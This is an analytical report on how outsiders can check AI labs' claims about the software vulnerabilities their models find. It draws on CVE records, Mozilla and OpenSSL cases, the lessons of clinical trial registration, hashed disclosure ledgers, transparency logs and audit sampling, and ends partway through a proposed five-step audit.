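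Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the difference. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in all. That total includes the 271 from Mythos. Mozilla found the other 45 through other methods, such as manual code inspection, other AI models and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual input until it crashes). The shared entries credit Mozilla's staff and don't mention Anthropic or Claude.

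The three entries that credit Anthropic came from separate reports it had sent Mozilla a couple of months earlier. So a search of the advisory for Anthropic's name finds three flaws, none of them among the 271.

Outsiders can use the shared entries to set an upper limit of 316, but they have to rely on Mozilla for how many of those bugs Mythos found. Mozilla's count is more credible than Anthropic's would be, since Mozilla's engineers had to fix the bugs, but it isn't fully independent because the two companies were working together. Mozilla also published 12 bug reports months earlier than it normally would, so that experts could judge the quality of the work. It says its choice of reports was somewhat arbitrary, so the sample shows what the AI-assisted work can find but not what a typical finding looks like.

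Shared entries also hide differences in severity. All three entries are rated high, but Mozilla rated 80 of the 271 bugs moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla's practice is more open than some. Other browser makers may not assign CVE numbers to flaws their own staff find, in which case 271 fixes could leave no CVE records.

### Other findings that the search misses

Anthropic's dashboard counts 503 GitHub advisories but only 230 CVE records, so probably at least 273 of the advisories have no matching CVE number. VulnCheck reads GitHub advisories, but its total of 442 includes only CVE records.

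Some flaws are patched without public notice. In May, Anthropic knew of 97 patched flaws, of which 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory. A search of public advisories would miss the other nine. There may also have been unannounced fixes that Anthropic hadn't noticed.

Flaws in online services often have no CVE record, and when a Glasswing partner does publish one, the record doesn't have to name the tool that found the flaw.

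Credits can also be too vague to use. Mozilla credits CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in Firefox's encryption library, to "sseehra", without naming an employer. A search for "Anthropic" would miss it, but Anthropic's own list includes it. Sseehra may have reported the flaw for Anthropic, or the two may have found it separately, in which case counting it as Anthropic's could give the company too much credit.

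The same search works for OpenAI, with the same gaps. In May, Mozilla (2026) credited "OpenAI Preparedness, Bill Demirkapi" with reporting a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

### Flaws that others found first

One of the 40 records on VulnCheck's April list is CVE-2026-28386, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that can crash some programs. According to OpenSSL's advisory (2026), two researchers at the security firm AISLE reported it on 6 January and wrote the fix. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March.

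The CVE record (CVE Program, 2026) lists all three people as "reporter", so it doesn't show who reported the flaw first. But it shows that OpenSSL had reserved a number for the flaw by 27 February, 11 days before Anthropic's report. Gaynor's report is still some evidence of skill, because OpenSSL hadn't yet published the flaw. It probably made no difference to OpenSSL's users, though, since OpenSSL's developers already knew about the flaw.

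AISLE's Stanislav Fort argues in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that a well-designed system for finding flaws matters more than having the most capable model. AISLE sells such a system. Fort is also only guessing when he writes that Gaynor "likely" used Mythos, and he concedes that one shared flaw can't support sweeping conclusions.

AISLE's own count has the same problem. Fort lists CVE-2026-28389 among five flaws that AISLE discovered in that OpenSSL release, while acknowledging that others had reported it too. OpenSSL's advisory lists six separate reports between 13 February and 30 March, and AISLE's was the last. If all six finders included the flaw in their totals, anyone adding those totals would count it six times.

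Sometimes the maintainer has already fixed the flaw when the report arrives. In September, when the ledger had 202 fixed entries, Garrity found that this was true of 18 findings whose details Anthropic had revealed. Some of the 18 may have wrong dates, since Anthropic says it sometimes has to correct dates. Anthropic's total of patched flaws shouldn't include flaws fixed before they were reported, because it counts only later patches, but the count of CVE records can include them. In June, for example, Garrity pointed to a flaw in the workflow software Temporal that the maintainer had apparently patched before Anthropic reported it. The flaw, CVE-2026-5199, was still on Anthropic's list in November.

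To estimate what a program has added, an outsider would have to exclude flaws that someone else had already reported or fixed. They would also have to exclude flaws that an unrestricted model found to judge whether restricted access was worthwhile. Nobody can do this reliably for the 442 records yet, because most CVE records don't include the date of the first report or the name of the model.

### A rise across 21 organisations

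Outsiders can also ignore credits and check whether the total number of published flaws has changed. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla. It left out other sources to avoid unreliable submissions. The count for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

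That ratio has since come down. Organisations often rate or amend CVE records after publishing them, and the earlier high has risen from about 440 to about 490 in newer data. Epoch AI (2026) now puts June at about 1,550, a little over three times that high, and July at about 2,500, about five times.

The increase is too large to be ordinary variation, but Epoch AI's data can't show which program caused it. June and July together exceeded the earlier monthly record by about 3,070 flaws. Even if all 442 of VulnCheck's records were severe, came from these 21 organisations and appeared in those two months, they would account for only about 14% of the excess.

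The rest could include findings by Glasswing partners who didn't name the tool, and findings from Daybreak, firms such as AISLE, or researchers using public models. Epoch AI thinks AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that part of the rise may come from more people looking for them.

A fairer test would compare companies inside and outside the program. If Glasswing caused much of the rise, its members' counts should have grown faster than other companies' once members had access. At least seven of the 21 organisations belong to launch partners: Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. But a comparison group is hard to find because Anthropic hasn't named most of the later members. Oracle, for example, wasn't on the launch list but had become a partner by late May. If Anthropic published the members' names and the dates they joined, outsiders could at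 least attempt the comparison. The comparison would still probably understate the effect of AI in general, since companies outside Glasswing could use other models.

### What each record should include

Six pieces of information would make it much easier to connect a lab's claims to public records. All of them already appear somewhere, but rarely together.

| Information | What an outsider could check with it | Where it already appears |
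|---|---|---|
| CVE or GHSA identifier | Whether the flaw has a public record, and whether a total counts it twice | Anthropic's entries for revealed findings |
| Finder credit | Who reported the flaw and which organisation they worked for | The CVE record for the FreeBSD flaw |
| Model | Whether the restricted model found it | Anthropic's entry for CVE-2026-5446 |
| Dates of report and patch | Whether someone else reported or fixed it first | OpenSSL's advisory |
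| Severity vector (the answers behind a CVSS score) | Where two ratings differ | CISA's addition to the FreeBSD record |
| Fixing change | What was wrong in the code and how the maintainer corrected it | FreeBSD's advisory |

The CVE format has a credit type for tools, so a maintainer could enter "Claude Mythos Preview" there and credit the finder separately. Anthropic names the model in its entry for CVE-2026-5446, so it could presumably do the same for other findings. Anthropic's entry for another wolfSSL flaw, *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), also includes the code that fixed the problem and the outside firm's verdict.

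The dates need clear definitions. In the data file for the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic gives a discovery date of 20 March, but it sent the report on 19 March. The later date is presumably when someone logged the finding. An outsider comparing discovery dates to see who found a flaw first could get the wrong answer.

Identifiers also have to stay the same. Anthropic listed the Ghost flaw on its ledger as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR in June, but by November listed it as ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anyone following the finding by its original identifier would have had to match it again using the CVE number.

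When many bugs share one CVE number, the advisory could list the total and the number each method found. Mozilla gave most of this information in a blog post, so adding it to the advisory would take little work.

The CVE Program could require some of these details from labs in its pilot. Its current conditions cover affected versions and the type of flaw, but they don't require a lab to name the model or give the date it first reported the flaw.

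## Clinical trial registration and hashed ledgers

CVE records cover flaws that somebody accepted, so they can't show how often a lab was wrong. For that, outsiders need a record that the lab made before the results were public and can't quietly edit afterwards. Medical researchers have made such records for more than 20 years by registering each clinical trial's question before they know the answer. With its newer disclosure ledger, Anthropic instead seals an answer it already has, before outsiders can read it.

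### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing a group that gets it with a group that doesn't. For a long time, researchers who got a disappointing result could leave it unpublished, and few people would know about the trial. Suppose different teams run 40 trials of a useless drug. By the usual statistical standard, about one will show a benefit by chance. If only the team that ran that trial publishes, doctors will read that the drug works.

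Researchers can also mislead readers about a single trial by switching outcomes. A heart trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other things. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, but with 20 unrelated measures the chance that it appears to help on at least one is about 40%. The researchers can then write their paper as if that measure had been the trial's main outcome from the start.

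Registration addresses both problems. Before a trial starts, the researchers enter its plan in a public register, including the primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. Anyone can later see that the trial took place and compare the paper with the plan. A 1997 US law created the largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, but researchers had little reason to use it until journals required registration. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial that began after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

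The rule helped, but many trials were still not registered. A systematic review, *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 19 studies of 5,144 published trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some researchers also registered their trials too late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials whose main data collection ended between 2014 and 2017, and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

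The editors' rule did little about unpublished results because it affected only papers that researchers submitted. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring researchers to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day. The law exempts many studies, including early safety trials of drugs and studies of behavioural treatments, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until the government settled the question with a rule that took effect in January 2017.

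### Large heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder. They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so missing trials would not distort the comparison much.

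Seventeen (57%) of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, so the researchers could have reported success if they had been free to choose which result to emphasise. Kaplan and Irvin thought that without the requirement to name a primary outcome, the success rate after 2000 might have looked much the same as before.

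Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. About the same share of trials used a placebo before 2000 (60%) and after (64%), so the drop didn't come from comparing more new drugs with effective old ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. They therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop.

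Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so the researchers can't have registered them there in advance. Kaplan and Irvin required only that trials be registered before publication. Late registration can still stop researchers from switching outcomes to suit the results, but only if they register before seeing those results.

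### Outsiders compare papers with plans

Registration doesn't prevent outcome switching unless somebody checks the register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan), or with its register entry if no pre-trial protocol was available. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. They counted a changed outcome as an error only if the paper didn't declare the change, since researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan.

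The team found undeclared changes in 58 of the 67 papers (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 papers, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, but took 150 days on average. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the papers broke. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

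Goldacre and colleagues also published their working sheets for every trial so that authors and editors could challenge them. The challenges revealed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Goldacre's team also declared two changes to their own plan, as they were asking others to do.

Results in papers can also differ from those the same researchers post on the register. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one such discrepancy for 74% of the late-stage trials they examined in high-impact journals (*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*).

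### Late results and missing fines

The 2007 law set a deadline, so outsiders can easily check whether a sponsor complied. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%), late for 964 (23%), and not at all for 1,523 (36%).

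The US government complied with its own law in only 31% of the trials it sponsored, and companies did much better. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Companies may have more staff for this work, but they also need the FDA to approve their products, which may give them more reason to comply.

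The check was harder because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug, which sometimes determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues left out trials for which this information was decisive. But the law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor can't excuse a missed deadline by saying it entered the wrong date.

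DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement. Enforcement has increased only slightly since then. As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* shows no fines for any of the eight. A company that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe more than $3 million. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA refused but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October.

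The FDA tried reminders on 30 March 2026, writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% and attributes the difference to a badly written law that makes it hard to tell which trials it covers. This is probably the tracker that DeVito's group maintains, in which case the share of trials missing results has fallen from 36% in 2019 to 21.5% without any fines.

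Public embarrassment may explain part of that fall. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), the group behind the petition, used tracker data to press 39 sponsors with many missing results, and their average compliance rose, according to its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*. Health groups are pressing for compliance in Europe too, where a study found that half of medicine trials breached a newer transparency law. Twenty groups complained to the European Medicines Agency in June 2026, and the agency announced new measures in July (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

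Registration seems to work best when outsiders compare the register with what researchers publish and somebody can withhold something the researchers want. The NHLBI pays for its trials and adopted registration early, and all of its large trials after 2000 were registered. Among published trials in general, only about half were registered by 2015. The journals in the COMPare study could have refused to publish the 58 papers, but they didn't.

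### How Anthropic's ledger works

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw, but it can publish a hash of them. A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length, and always turns the same document into the same string. Anyone who later receives the document can hash it and see whether the strings match.

As a simplified example, suppose a lab finds a flaw in file 12 at line 345. It writes the location as 12345, squares it to get 152,399,025, and publishes only the last four digits, 9025. After patching the flaw, the lab reveals the location, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the lab had instead claimed the flaw was at line 346, the calculation would have given 3716, and readers would have seen that it didn't match the published digits.

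A good commitment has to be *binding*, meaning the lab can't find a second document with the same hash. The toy version isn't binding because the square of 2345 also ends in 9025, so the lab could later claim to have meant file 2.

It also has to be *hiding*, which means outsiders can't work out the document from the hash. The toy version fails here too, because an attacker could instantly try all 100,000 five-digit numbers and find that only 400 give 9025, leaving far fewer places to look for the flaw.

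Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a far stronger function that produces a 128-character hash. Nobody has found two documents with the same SHA-3-512 hash, and finding a pair by trying documents at random would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

The document that Anthropic hashes has a fixed format, because a single extra space would change the hash. It names the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the flaw, and describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. It also gives the time of discovery, the severity ratings by Claude and the outside firm, and a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. At first the ledger shows only the document's hash and a date. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can check it against the hash in a few seconds with free software.

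The ledger probably hides enough in practice, because an attacker who suspected a certain flaw in a certain project would have to guess the document's exact wording and times to confirm it. The usual extra protection is to include a long random number in the document, which makes even a short, predictable text impossible to guess. Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include such a number.

The commitment binds Anthropic only to what was in the document. Anthropic records a field as "null" if it doesn't know the value when it computes the hash or chooses not to commit to one. It could therefore name a project, leave the description empty, and write the description months later, and the hash would still match. Readers who check a hash should also check which fields were empty.

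Anthropic has sensible rules for corrections. If the outside firm changes its severity rating after it is sealed, the public page shows the new rating, marked as revised, next to the sealed one. If a patch date was wrong, it stays visible with the correction. Anthropic says it never removes a hash.

The one exception to this openness is that Anthropic can withdraw a finding it has already revealed. The page then keeps the hash and the identifiers but no longer offers the document, so outsiders can check the hash only if somebody saved a copy.

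### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the revealed document is the one Anthropic sealed. So if a lab recorded a vague suspicion in June and published the hash that month, it couldn't rewrite the description after a maintainer found the real problem in July and pass it off as the original.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the document a lab reveals is true, because a lab can hash a false report as easily as a correct one. Someone still has to reproduce the flaw or read the patch to check the report.

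A matching hash also doesn't prove when the lab wrote the document. Anthropic says the "Date committed" on its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. Suppose a rival publishes a report of a flaw on 10 June. On 11 June, a dishonest lab could write its own report of the flaw, hash it, and list the hash on its ledger with the date 1 June. When the lab revealed the report, the hash would match. Only someone with a copy of the ledger from before 10 June could show that the entry hadn't been there.

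The FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 shows that this limitation matters even if Anthropic is honest. Garrity looked for the flaw on the ledger in June, after FreeBSD had published it, and didn't find it. Anthropic added the hash later, so the hash isn't evidence that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the public did.

### A lab that commits to a thousand guesses

A lab with a poor model could try to look good by sealing many guesses and revealing only the correct ones. If its model produced 1,000 reports, of which 50 were right, and the lab could delete the other 950, readers would see 50 sealed reports that all turned out to be true.

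Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes this harder. All 1,000 entries would stay on the ledger, with 950 marked as withdrawn, so readers could see that at most one in 20 had led to anything.

But they couldn't tell why the lab had withdrawn the 950. When Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash, the date and the mark. The finding may have been wrong, it may have duplicated an already known flaw, or Anthropic may have edited a detail and sealed the document again. The lab's success rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 950 findings were wrong, to 100%, if all 950 were earlier versions of the same 50 reports. The same uncertainty applies to the real ledger, on which Anthropic had marked 2,073 of 7,349 entries as duplicate or withdrawn by November.

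Anthropic could fix most of this by choosing a reason from a short list for every withdrawal, and by linking each edited document's old hash to its new one. Neither step would reveal anything about a flaw to attackers. When a finding was wrong, Anthropic could also publish the whole document, since a nonexistent flaw is rarely useful to an attacker. Readers could then study the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

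A lab can also avoid the withdrawn mark by never unsealing a bad entry. A deadline for unsealing every entry prevents this only if the lab meets it. In June, Garrity counted ten findings still sealed past Anthropic's 90-day limit.

The most important gap is that Anthropic makes ledger entries only for findings it has reported or plans to report, so at most 19% of its candidates had an entry in November. A lab could have outside reviewers reject thousands of bad candidates before entering the survivors, and its ledger would contain almost no failures. Anthropic publishes how many candidates the outside firms have reviewed and confirmed, but readers can't check those totals against the ledger.

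The remedy would be to hash each candidate automatically when the model produces it, before anybody knows whether it's right. Each verdict could then be recorded next to an existing hash, which would be much closer to registering a trial. The ledger would be about five times as long, but a computer could easily handle that.

### Outside timestamps and append-only logs

Anthropic could have an outside timestamping service record the dates of its documents. The service receives a document's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. The lab keeps the signed receipt and publishes it with the document. The receipt proves that the document existed by that time, and the hash doesn't reveal the flaw to the service. A lab that doesn't want to rely on a single service can use several, or print the hash in a newspaper.

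The lab can cover all its findings with one stamp, because any number of hashes can be combined into one. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the lab hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and then AB and CD to get a single value called the root. If anyone changes A, AB changes, and so does the root. To prove that C was part of the set, the lab only has to supply D and AB, which anyone who has C can use to recompute the root. With all 7,349 of Anthropic's entries, such a proof would need about 13 hashes.

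A timestamp stops a lab from backdating a document but not from hiding one. The lab could timestamp 1,000 documents and show receipts for only the best 50. To prevent this, outsiders need a log that they can all read and that nobody can delete entries from.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects people from fake websites. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it in a digital certificate. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Google had no easy way to know this certificate existed. Its engineers then designed a system in which authorities submit certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

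Each log combines its entries into a root as described above, and the operator signs a new root as the log grows. The operator can prove to anyone who kept an old root that the new log contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. The operator can't produce this proof if it has deleted or altered an old entry. It could still show different logs to different people, so the people watching the log have to compare the roots they receive.

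Anthropic already does a small part of this by publishing a hash of the data behind each update of its dashboard. Anyone who saved the 2 November hash can tell whether Anthropic has since changed that update's data. But the hash is on Anthropic's own page, so if nobody saved it, Anthropic could replace the data and the hash together. Anthropic could close this gap with very little effort by sending each new hash to a few universities or security firms.

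Certificate Transparency works partly because Google's Chrome browser enforces it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without proof of logging, so certificates from an authority that skips the log don't work in Chrome. A lab that leaves its failures off a ledger faces no similar penalty. Outsiders could use a public log to check that Anthropic had never removed an entry, but not that it had made all the entries it should have.

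### What a lab could register in advance

Readers need to know what a lab set out to do to find out what is missing from its report. A lab could register a program the way researchers register a clinical trial, in a dated public document that it writes before it runs the model. The table gives an invented example for a program that scans open-source software.

| Item | Example | What it would make visible |
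|---|---|---|
| Scope | One named model, with the same instructions and the same spending limit for each project | A switch to a better model or a bigger budget halfway through |
| Targets | The current versions of 200 projects, on a list that the lab hashes now and reveals later | Projects in which the model found nothing |
| Measures | Primary: the share of 400 randomly chosen candidates that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities within 90 days | A change to a more flattering measure |
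| Stopping rule | The lab stops after 200 projects or on 31 July, whichever comes first | An early stop after a lucky run |
| Report date | 30 November, whatever the results | A report that never appears |

The list of targets is a good use for a hash, since naming the projects could attract attackers to them. But the names of popular open-source projects are easy to guess, so the lab needs to add a long random number to the list before hashing it.

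The stopping rule matters because a lab that can stop whenever it likes can make a mediocre result look good. Suppose half of a model's candidates are real, and a firm reviews them in batches of ten. The chance that at least seven in a given batch are real is about 17%. If the lab can have up to five batches reviewed, stop at the first with at least seven real candidates, and publish only that batch, its chance of reporting a rate of 70% or more rises to about 61%.

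Registration would also have settled some doubts about Anthropic's 2026 figures. A registered plan for the partner survey would have defined a "verified" flaw. A registered plan for comparing severity ratings would have required Anthropic to explain why so many downgraded flaws from May were missing from the November table.

Registration allows changes, so a lab could register this kind of work even though it might consider the work exploratory. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 during the summer, and nobody could have said in April how many flaws the model would find or how quickly maintainers would respond. The COMPare team accepted any change that the researchers had declared, and a lab could add a dated amendment when it brings in a new model. It could also register one modest study a year and leave most of its work unregistered, as long as it didn't present the unregistered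 work as planned in advance.

Registration would work less well for the private half of these programs. A company that scans its own code is unlikely to publish its plans, and without them outsiders would have nothing to compare its results with. The lab could still register what it will ask its partners and when it will publish their answers.

Experience with clinical trials suggests that a register without consequences would be of limited use. Labs announce their results on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. The CVE Program has some power over labs that want to join its pilot. It could require them to log each finding publicly before contacting the maintainer, and remove any lab that didn't. Customers have more power. A bank choosing between two labs' models could ignore any success rate that the lab hadn't registered in advance.

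## Independent attestation

A sealed ledger can't show that a lab's account of a flaw is true. Outsiders with the skill can check the account themselves if the flaw was in public code and has been fixed. For most of the flaws Glasswing partners find in their own systems, outsiders need an attestation from someone who has seen more of the evidence.

The value of an attestation depends on who examined the claim, who chose and paid them, what they could see, and what they may publish. A problem with any one of these can undermine the attestation, even if the other three are sound. Suppose a lab with a mediocre tool hires five competent reviewers, each with a 20% chance of being impressed, and may withhold any report it doesn't like. The chance that at least one reviewer is impressed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the lab will usually have a favourable report to publish even though no reviewer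 did anything wrong.

| Who examined the claim | Who chose and paid them | What they could see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms that triage Anthropic's findings | Anthropic | The candidates Anthropic sends them, and the public code | Anthropic publishes their verdicts |
| Cloudflare, on flaws in its own systems | Cloudflare pays its own staff, but Anthropic admits members and offers them usage credits | All of its own findings and nobody else's | Since May, whatever meets responsible-disclosure standards |
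| The UK's AI Security Institute, on a model's abilities | The British government | A model that the lab agrees to share | Its own test results |
| A financial auditor, on a company's accounts | The company, under rules set by law | The company's books and staff | An opinion in a standard form |

### The six triage firms

Anthropic engaged six security firms to check its open-source findings and lists the firms on the dashboard's About page. The firms can test everything themselves because the code is public, so their verdicts are much better evidence than the model's own opinion.

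The reviewing firms aren't fully independent, since Anthropic gives them the work and a firm that wants more of it has a reason not to be difficult. There's no sign that any firm has deliberately skewed a verdict, and the firms also have a good reason to be careful, because each confirmed report goes to a maintainer who will soon notice if the flaw isn't real. Honest mistakes are more likely, and Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have accepted or rejected a finding in error. Some early verdicts came from Anthropic itself, which wrote in May that it had assessed "a small number" of the 1,752 findings reviewed by then. It could easily have counted those separately.

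A bigger gap is that each firm presumably sees only its own share of the candidates. A firm that reviewed 1,000 candidates and rejected 60 can vouch for those numbers, but it can't tell whether Anthropic's total includes every rejection by the other five. Only Anthropic vouches for the 94.2% true positive rate, even though outside firms vouch for the verdicts behind it. If each firm published how many candidates it had reviewed and how many it had confirmed, readers could calculate the rate themselves.

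Anthropic could also measure how often the firms make mistakes by sending the same 100 candidates to two of them without telling either firm. Whenever the two disagree about whether a bug is real, one of them is wrong. If they disagreed on 16 candidates, at least 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) would be wrong. The true number could be higher, because both firms can make the same mistake.

### Partners and government institutes

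Cloudflare is better placed than any triage firm to judge findings in its own systems, because its engineers know the code and have to fix it. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but it gave neither rate. The model could be wrong 35% of the time and still beat human testers who are wrong 40% of the time. The claim would be useful evidence if Cloudflare published how many reports its staff had checked and how many they had rejected.

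Government institutes are funded independently of the lab but usually depend on it for access. The UK's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the lab provides it, and a lab that disliked the results could be slower to provide the next one. These institutes also mostly test what a model can do. A good result in a simulated attack makes it more believable that the model found many flaws, but it doesn't show whether partners verified 129,000 of them.

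### What accountants mean by assurance

"Independently verified" can describe anything from a phone call to a year's work. Accountants have had to use more precise terms, because investors rely on their statements and can sue over them. They distinguish two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and a separate kind of work called agreed-upon procedures.

With *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the figures are correct in all material respects. This is the standard for a company's annual accounts. It's high but well short of certainty, especially if managers have conspired to forge the records.

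With *limited assurance*, the accountant does less, often mainly questioning staff and looking for figures that don't fit together. The accountant then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures were wrong. An accountant who checked very little would also notice nothing, so the value of this conclusion depends on how thorough the checks were. Readers can easily mistake it for a weaker statement that the figures are right.

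In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the exact steps beforehand. The accountant carries them out and reports the result of each, without giving an opinion. A report might read, "We drew 100 entries from the list at random and found a matching code change for 97." Readers must decide for themselves what the results imply. The client may pick steps that can't embarrass it, such as checking that a spreadsheet adds up.

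Agreed-upon procedures are probably the best place to start with the labs' security figures. An accountant can't give an opinion that 129,000 flaws are "verified" without a standard for what that means, and none exists yet. A published list of steps would at least let security experts point out any missing steps.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms, including social media companies, and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The detailed rules call for reasonable assurance. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. The auditor gives a verdict on each duty in the law: positive, positive with comments, or negative.

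The companies published the first reports in late 2024. The auditors found that the platforms met many of their duties, but several platforms received a negative overall opinion because failing one duty is enough to produce one. A company that receives less than a fully positive opinion must publish its response to the auditor's recommendations. So auditors will report bad findings about a company that chooses and pays them, at least when the law sets the form of the report.

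Critics were more troubled by how the auditors had decided what counted as compliance. Many of the DSA's duties are vague, such as the requirement that a platform act "diligently". Daniel Holznagel, writing for the DSA Observatory in 2025, complained that auditors had let the platforms define too much of what these duties meant. A platform can then get a positive verdict by meeting an easy target it set for itself. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the duties the public most wanted to know about.

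The audits didn't make the platforms' figures consistent either. In the second half of 2025, after the first audits, X's report still listed far more actions than X had recorded in the public database. An auditor with access to X's internal systems could find out which number was wrong.

The word "verified" could cause the same definition problem in reports from Anthropic or its partners. If each partner decides for itself what counts as a flaw, an auditor can confirm that all of them followed their own rules, but the total will still be meaningless. The auditor should therefore use one written definition that people outside the lab have already had a chance to criticise.

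### Testing a long list with a hundred items

An auditor can find out whether a list of 129,000 flaws is roughly right by checking a random sample. If 3% of the entries were false, the chance that 100 random entries would all be correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5%. So an auditor who checks 100 random entries and finds no errors can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the entries are false.

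With 100 random entries, an auditor can estimate the error rate of a list of 129,000 about as precisely as that of a list of 5,000. But a sample of 100 with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which is almost 3,900 false entries in the longer list. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 random entries with no errors.

One error in 100 raises the upper limit to about 4.7%, so a single mistake doesn't invalidate the result. A badly inflated list would almost certainly fail. If one entry in ten were false, the chance of drawing 100 accurate ones would be about 1 in 38,000.

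All of this depends on the sample being random, and Anthropic's triage queue doesn't produce a random sample because it puts the most severe candidates first. Suppose the model rates 200 of 1,000 candidates as severe, and 95% of those are real, compared with half of the other 800. Reviewers who check 100 of the severe candidates will confirm about 95, and a reader might conclude that about 950 of the 1,000 are real. The actual number is 590 (190 severe and 400 others). Checking all 200 severe candidates wouldn't correct the mistake, because the sample would still include none of the other 800.

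Severity-first review is still the right way to protect users, because maintainers should learn about the worst flaws soonest. A random check would therefore have to run alongside it.

### An audit of the partner totals

The Glasswing survey total is a good candidate for a random audit because most of the flaws are in private code, where outsiders can't check them any other way. A workable audit would have five steps.

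1. The auditor publishes a definition of a verified flaw, with borderline cases, and says what evidence a partner must keep.
2. Each partner lists its flaws, one per line, and adds a long random number to each line. It gives the auditor the number of lines and a single hash covering the whole list. The auditor publishes the combined total and the hashes.
3. The auditor then draws the lines using a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery on a date already announced.
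4. For each line drawn, the partner shows the auditor the original finding, the code before and after the fix, and proof that the line was on the sealed list.
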